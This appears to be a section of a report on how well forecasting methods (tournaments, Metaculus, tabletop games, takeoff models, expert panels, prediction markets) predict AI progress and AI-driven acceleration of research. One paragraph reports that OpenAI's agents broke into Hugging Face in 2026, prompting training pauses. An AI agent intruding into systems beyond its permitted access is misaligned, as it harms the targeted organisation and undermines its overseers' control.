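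The persuasion tournament of 2022 gives a longer test. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reports the probabilities that participants had given to this happening by 2025:

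| Group | Probability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

The experts came closer, but both groups would have scored much better with a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. Both also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. Across all the tournament's settled questions, including those on other subjects, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups.

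The AI questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because one development can settle several of them. Reasoning models improved scores in mathematics, science and programming at about the same time. A forecaster's results on all of those questions would therefore have depended on whether they foresaw these models.

The outcomes so far are similar for LEAP, the institute's monthly panel. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A sharper comparison will be possible at the end of the year. The median LEAP expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by then, while the simulation that Lifland and Kokotajlo use to represent the scenario's pace puts it at about 120 hours (three working weeks), 35 times as long. METR may have trouble measuring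 a horizon near 120 hours, but it should be able to tell which forecast was closer.

### Why Metaculus dates moved later

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected date of AGI moved later while benchmark scores rose. At the start of 2025, forecasters gave a 50% chance that the first general AI system would exist by 2031, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review by Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. On 26 July 2026, the median on Metaculus' own list of questions was October 2032.

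The passage of time alone can explain much of this shift. The median was six to seven years away at the beginning of 2025 and a little over six in July 2026. A forecaster who gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving each year always has a median about six years ahead. After 18 months without AGI, the median date is therefore 18 months later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing discouraging.

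One possible reason rising scores didn't bring the date closer is that many forecasters had already expected them to rise, perhaps by more than they did. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that Greenblatt had found reasonably compelling. They suggested that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but by less than he had thought it might, so he could reasonably push his dates later even as capabilities improved.

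The forecasters may also doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares participants' benchmark forecasts with their dates for AI that outperforms people at every task. Those who expected such AI before 2030 generally predicted higher scores, but two people can expect identical scores and disagree by decades about when it will arrive because one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what matters. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. One concrete reason for such doubt is that the Metaculus question requires a system that can also assemble a model car from instructions, and a higher score in mathematics has little bearing on that ability.

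Comparing a median at only two dates can also hide changes in between. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again over about the same period. The table shows its authors' medians for the full automation of coding, except that the April 2025 entries are for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
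| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August 2026, both were roughly back where they had started. All of these dates, and the Metaculus medians, predate METR's report on Anthropic.

### The games and the events of 2026

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their patterns from Intelligence Rising games played between 2020 and 2024, which can be compared with events as of 2026. In the games, companies raced one another and often neglected safety internally, several teams neared the most advanced AI at about the same time, and cooperation came late.

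OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, according to the Associated Press.

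Governments became more involved at the end of September. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Some of these events resemble the games. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the top American companies were within about two months of one another at the end of 2025, and both companies that paused did so only after their AI systems had caused trouble. But the pauses can also count against the games, because companies that neglect safety wouldn't be expected to stop training voluntarily. Whether cooperation came late depends on when a takeoff begins, which nobody knows yet. The accord and the dialogue were late if it begins in 2027, but early if it begins in 2040. Nothing in these events corresponds to the games' most dramatic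 pattern, in which governments use military force against the leading developer.

Such matches are easy to find in hindsight. Suppose a game has five patterns, each loose enough that someone looking back over an eventful year has a 60% chance of finding an example, whether or not the game can predict anything. They would find examples of at least three of the five about 68% of the time, so the comparison is very weak evidence that the games have predictive value.

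The organisers could get better evidence by writing down specific predictions in advance. After a series of games, they might predict that a leading company will resume training within three months of announcing a pause, and give the share of games in which this happened. They would also need to compare their predictions with others, for example those of people who hadn't played, because a correct prediction that everybody else also made is little evidence that the games help.

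### Forecasts of the acceleration itself

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a more direct test, because it estimates how much AI has sped up AI development. METR's central estimate, about twice the earlier pace, surprised forecasters who had committed to a lower number, including Greenblatt. In August, under the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's three sets of assumptions, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland and colleagues now think METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

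The same group had graded the scenario less than three months earlier and found that events were behind its timeline. Both results can be right because they concern different quantities. A forecaster can predict the level of AI capability well and still misjudge how fast it is changing, or why.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the ECI is rising by 3.75 points a quarter, but one expects that rate to continue and the other expects it to increase by 10% every quarter. Their predictions differ by less than half a point after six months, which is too little to detect, and by 13 points after two years. A one-year forecasting contest would hardly have separated them, although only one was predicting an acceleration.

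It isn't certain how badly the August forecasts missed, because METR's plausible range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline may also be too low. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and according to Infobae, it has warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the baseline, a measured doubling would be a speed-up of only about 1.7 times, and AI may not have caused all of it.

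Public data give a less clear result. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration rests largely on models that Anthropic hasn't released. A forecasting question about public models might therefore have resolved as "no acceleration" in the same month that METR reported a doubling.

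Naam's opposing evidence comes from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, with little or none from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable detail. He and METR may both be right if Anthropic is moving faster than its rivals, or if AI is improving quickly at well-defined tasks and slowly at messy ones. Equally detailed data on the same kind of work at all three companies would help distinguish between these explanations.

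A good test of acceleration must measure the rate of progress, rule out extra chips as the cause and name somebody who can see the data. Anthropic's safety policy comes close. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, thinks the company already meets it.

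The threshold has a weakness as a forecasting question because Anthropic itself decides when it has crossed it, and outsiders can't check the decision while most of the best evidence is redacted. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even full access might not settle the matter. A panel with access to the data could agree on the baseline and the rules of interpretation before it sees the next year's results. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis, which would at least give outsiders a second estimate to compare with METR's.

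The pace could double once and then hold steady, so forecasters also need to predict the pace for the following year. If it reaches three or four times the old pace by October 2027 without faster growth in compute, the feedback loop is probably getting stronger.

Some dated forecasts can soon be checked. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. They don't fully trust this result, with good reason, since it comes from the small fraction of simulations that fit. Also matching their estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date, and their simpler extrapolations mostly point to the second half of 2027. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, nearly all of these methods will have failed.

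METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) includes a question about a threefold acceleration before 2029, which can be resolved without defining a superhuman researcher. The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027. If growth in 2027 is only twice the old rate, it will have to be four times the old rate in 2028 for the two years to average three times.

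## Passing results from one method to another

Games, models and expert panels are rarely independent. Modellers ask experts to estimate quantities that nobody has measured, and game designers take the pace of AI progress from models. This borrowing can improve a forecast, but it can also make one guess look like several independent findings.

### Experts' answers in a model

In May 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, an interactive model of when transformative AI will arrive. "Transformative" here means that world output grows by more than 15% in a year. The model estimates how much compute such an AI would need by using scaling laws, which relate an AI's performance to the compute used to train it. It combines this estimate with projections of spending and algorithmic progress.

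Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced three of the default inputs with answers from the 2022 persuasion tournament and kept most of the others.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
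| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Differences in growth rates compound quickly. $60 million growing at 60% a year becomes about $6.6 billion in ten years, while $35 million growing at 9% a year becomes about $83 million.

The information behind all three dates is now old. Participants made their last changes in October 2022, when some of them thought that the cost of the largest training runs had stayed near $10 million for years. Epoch AI set its defaults in 2023, using research published after the tournament closed.

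The participants' direct forecasts of such growth by 2070, 3.75% for superforecasters and 16% for experts, were far lower than the model's results. Using the superforecasters' inputs lowered the model's probability from 76% to 53%, which cut the odds by a factor of about 3. Their direct forecast cut the odds by a further factor of 29, so most of their disagreement with Epoch AI's result did not come from the inputs they supplied. They may have doubted the model's estimate of the compute needed, doubted that such an AI would make the economy grow so fast, or never worked out what their views on spending implied. Whatever the reason, it would be wrong to quote 2065 as the superforecasters' date.

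The inputs weren't fully separate from the output either. Participants forecast spending as far ahead as 2050, and one very high forecast rested on the possibility of an AI-driven economic explosion. Someone who thought such an explosion unlikely had reason to forecast less. Both would have put a view about transformative AI into a model meant to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

### A game's estimate in a model

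Suppose a modeller wants to know how fast uplift will grow. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year. If uplift rises with the horizon to the power of 0.39, the exponent from METR's two-hour game, then:

8^0.39 ≈ 2.25

Uplift would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Despite its two decimal places, this figure is only partly based on measurement. The growth of time horizons comes from tests of real AI systems, but the exponent comes from the players' lower estimate of their uplift, which depended partly on Kwa's guesses as game master about a hypothetical AI.

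If the modeller uses the upper end of the players' range, an uplift of five, the exponent is 0.57 and uplift grows about 3.3-fold a year. Over three years, it grows 35-fold, compared with 11-fold when the exponent is 0.39. Drawing the exponent from a range instead of always using 0.39 would preserve some of this uncertainty in the simulation.

Kwa suggested that a version of the game about AI research could inform takeoff models. That is reasonable given how little better evidence there is, but the reasoning could become circular. If the next game master used a model built on the 0.39 exponent to decide how much the AI speeds up each task, players would probably report a similar uplift, and the second game would seem to confirm the first.

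### How *AI 2027* combined its sources

The scenario *AI 2027* drew on all three methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started again. They say about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives different figures, "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers.

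In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says the authors had already written much of the scenario when they made their timelines and takeoff forecasts. By then, moving the takeoff by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones, but otherwise they mainly used the two forecasts to explain reasoning they already had. The compute forecast came earlier, and they copied it into the scenario. To decide what goals the AI would have, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely.

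When work on AI 2027 began in 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast was close to 2027. The simulations later gave 2027 as one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder, but this was weak confirmation because the same people wrote the scenario and chose the simulations' settings.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for outside forecasts. *Timelines Forecast* reports the median dates from their preferred model as 2028 with Lifland's settings, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. FutureSearch clearly didn't just repeat their forecasts, but it explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that it had adopted their method, so the three dates differ because of the inputs. An error in the method would have affected all three. FutureSearch also warned that working within a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

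The games and the scenario influenced each other too. According to the AI Futures Project, its exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this point because it considers everything after it much harder to predict. Most sessions end with superintelligence, which is unsurprising given how close to it they start. The starting point doesn't determine everything, though. In some sessions China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

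### One guess counted several times

Double counting can happen even within a single forecast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) used three methods to estimate how much faster algorithms would improve in the scenario's takeoff once AI could do the work of the best human researchers. The methods gave speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected 417 because it felt too high and settled on 25, noting that the other two methods had "surprisingly converged".

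Those two methods both multiply by 2.5 to allow for every AI researcher being as good as a company's best employee. The factor comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would make progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median people. The authors assumed that today's mix of staff is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

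Both methods give about 10 without the shared factor, so the factor didn't cause their agreement. But the agreement doesn't show whether the factor is right. With a factor of 1.25, the low end of the authors' range, the results would have been 13 and 12, which agree just as well.

The speed-up of 25 then went into the takeoff simulation, which helped the authors space out the scenario's milestones. Games that follow the scenario's pace therefore depend slightly on what eight people told their friends. A player who leaves such a game convinced that takeoff will be fast could later pass on the same guess in an expert survey.

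Counting the same evidence more than once can greatly distort a forecast. Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, then learns something that is three times as likely to be true if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. The probability should rise to 43%. If the reader gets the same information from a model, a game and a panel, and treats it as three independent findings, the probability rises to 87%.

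This is a realistic danger because the field is small. Cunningham, the lead author of the growth model that produced the 15% threshold, also played in Kwa's game. Cunningham and colleagues thank Kwa for comments on their paper and cite METR's expert panel among their evidence for acceleration. *AI 2027* thanks Greenblatt, Cotra, Adler and Hadshar, among others, for reviewing the text, and all four have published their own work on forecasts or games about AI.

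None of this is improper, and reviewing a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it, since the AI critic Gary Marcus is on the same list. People who build models should also talk to people who run games, or each group will repeat mistakes that the other has already found. But to judge the strength of the evidence, readers have to trace each important number back to a measurement, a survey or somebody's judgment, and check whether the same source appears twice, rather than just count publications.

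### Letting a model choose the questions

A model can also help organisers choose what to ask a panel. They usually ask when some milestone will arrive, which requires experts to combine everything they know into one date. A model can identify a narrower question that the date depends on. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, that question is how much one ECI point adds to research effort, and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 15%.

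Few people could judge the value of a single ECI point. But the ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 7.5 every six months, and a factor of 1.15 per point compounds to about 2.9 over 7.5 points. Organisers could therefore ask research managers how much less they would achieve with the AI models of six months ago and the same staff and chips. If they say research would fall to about a third of its present level, the loop is near the threshold.

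The weakness of this approach is that a panel may be asked the wrong question. For example, if better algorithms help only when a company also buys more compute, the 15% threshold no longer applies, however accurately managers answer.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and donors pay for better answers by sponsoring markets on the effects of AI. Jabarian and Koh also co-wrote the paper with the 15% threshold. A market with few traders gives unreliable prices, which keeps traders away. Sponsors would break this cycle by paying people to post offers to buy and sell at similar prices, so that others can trade easily. The traders would still risk their own money on the outcome, unlike experts who receive a fee for answering a survey.

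Most of the proposed contracts are about employment, such as the number of people who will work in a given occupation in one, two or five years. Data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers about 830 occupations, would settle them. Other contracts would cover AI benchmarks. If the prices implied that capabilities would rise quickly but employment would barely change, this would suggest that traders expect AI to have little effect on jobs at first.

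Fradkin and colleagues set four requirements for a contract. Anyone must be able to check the result, the data must keep appearing in the same form, no trader should be able to manipulate the outcome, and enough people must care about it. They rule out data that depend on one company's voluntary disclosure. This excludes many of the growth model's inputs, such as uplift at Anthropic or the share of OpenAI's research spending that goes to inference. The markets would therefore be better at forecasting a takeoff's effects on employment than at measuring the feedback loop behind it. An outside evaluator with guaranteed access to company data could help by publishing the missing figures on a fixed schedule.

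The amount of sponsorship needed is also uncertain, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge. Money for betting is plentiful: Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars a month. But *How AI will save prediction markets* points out that skilled traders won't hold a year-long contract with an expected profit of 5% if US government bonds pay 6%. On $10 million of stakes, a subsidy would have to exceed $100,000 a year to close that gap. Prices are also public, so every potential sponsor has a reason to let somebody else pay.

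A cheaper version already exists. In reply to the proposal, a Metaculus employee said that the site runs a tournament on job automation with $35,000 in prizes and a team of paid forecasters.

Money doesn't guarantee independent opinions, either. One trader said that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that implies high confidence but contains no new information. Sponsors wouldn't set the price directly, so most traders reading the same few models is probably a greater risk. If modellers adjusted their settings to match the market, they would then partly be matching their own earlier forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people with a stake in AI companies may want to distort prices, which is easier when few others are trading.

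The proposal is worth trying for employment, where official data exist and many people need forecasts. For takeoff, a few figures from inside the companies would be more useful than a large market whose traders have to guess them.

### A workable order

Starting with a model makes sense because it can show which unknown quantity matters most. Experiments should then estimate that quantity where possible, and expert judgment should fill the gaps. Organisers should collect the experts' answers before telling them the threshold, because someone who knows it is 15% may give an answer close to that. Organisers should also ask experts for the final probability directly. In the persuasion tournament, the answers to that question revealed a disagreement that the inputs alone would not have shown.

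Game designers can then set takeoff speeds from the resulting range and observe how players respond. If groups usually agree on a pause during a slow takeoff but rarely during a fast one, the modeller can add pauses mainly to the slower simulations.

Modellers could also publish the source of each input and rerun the simulation with each doubtful source removed or replaced. For the takeoff in *AI 2027*, this would mean replacing the factor of 2.5 with 1.25 and then with 5, the ends of the authors' range, and reporting how far the date of superintelligence moves.
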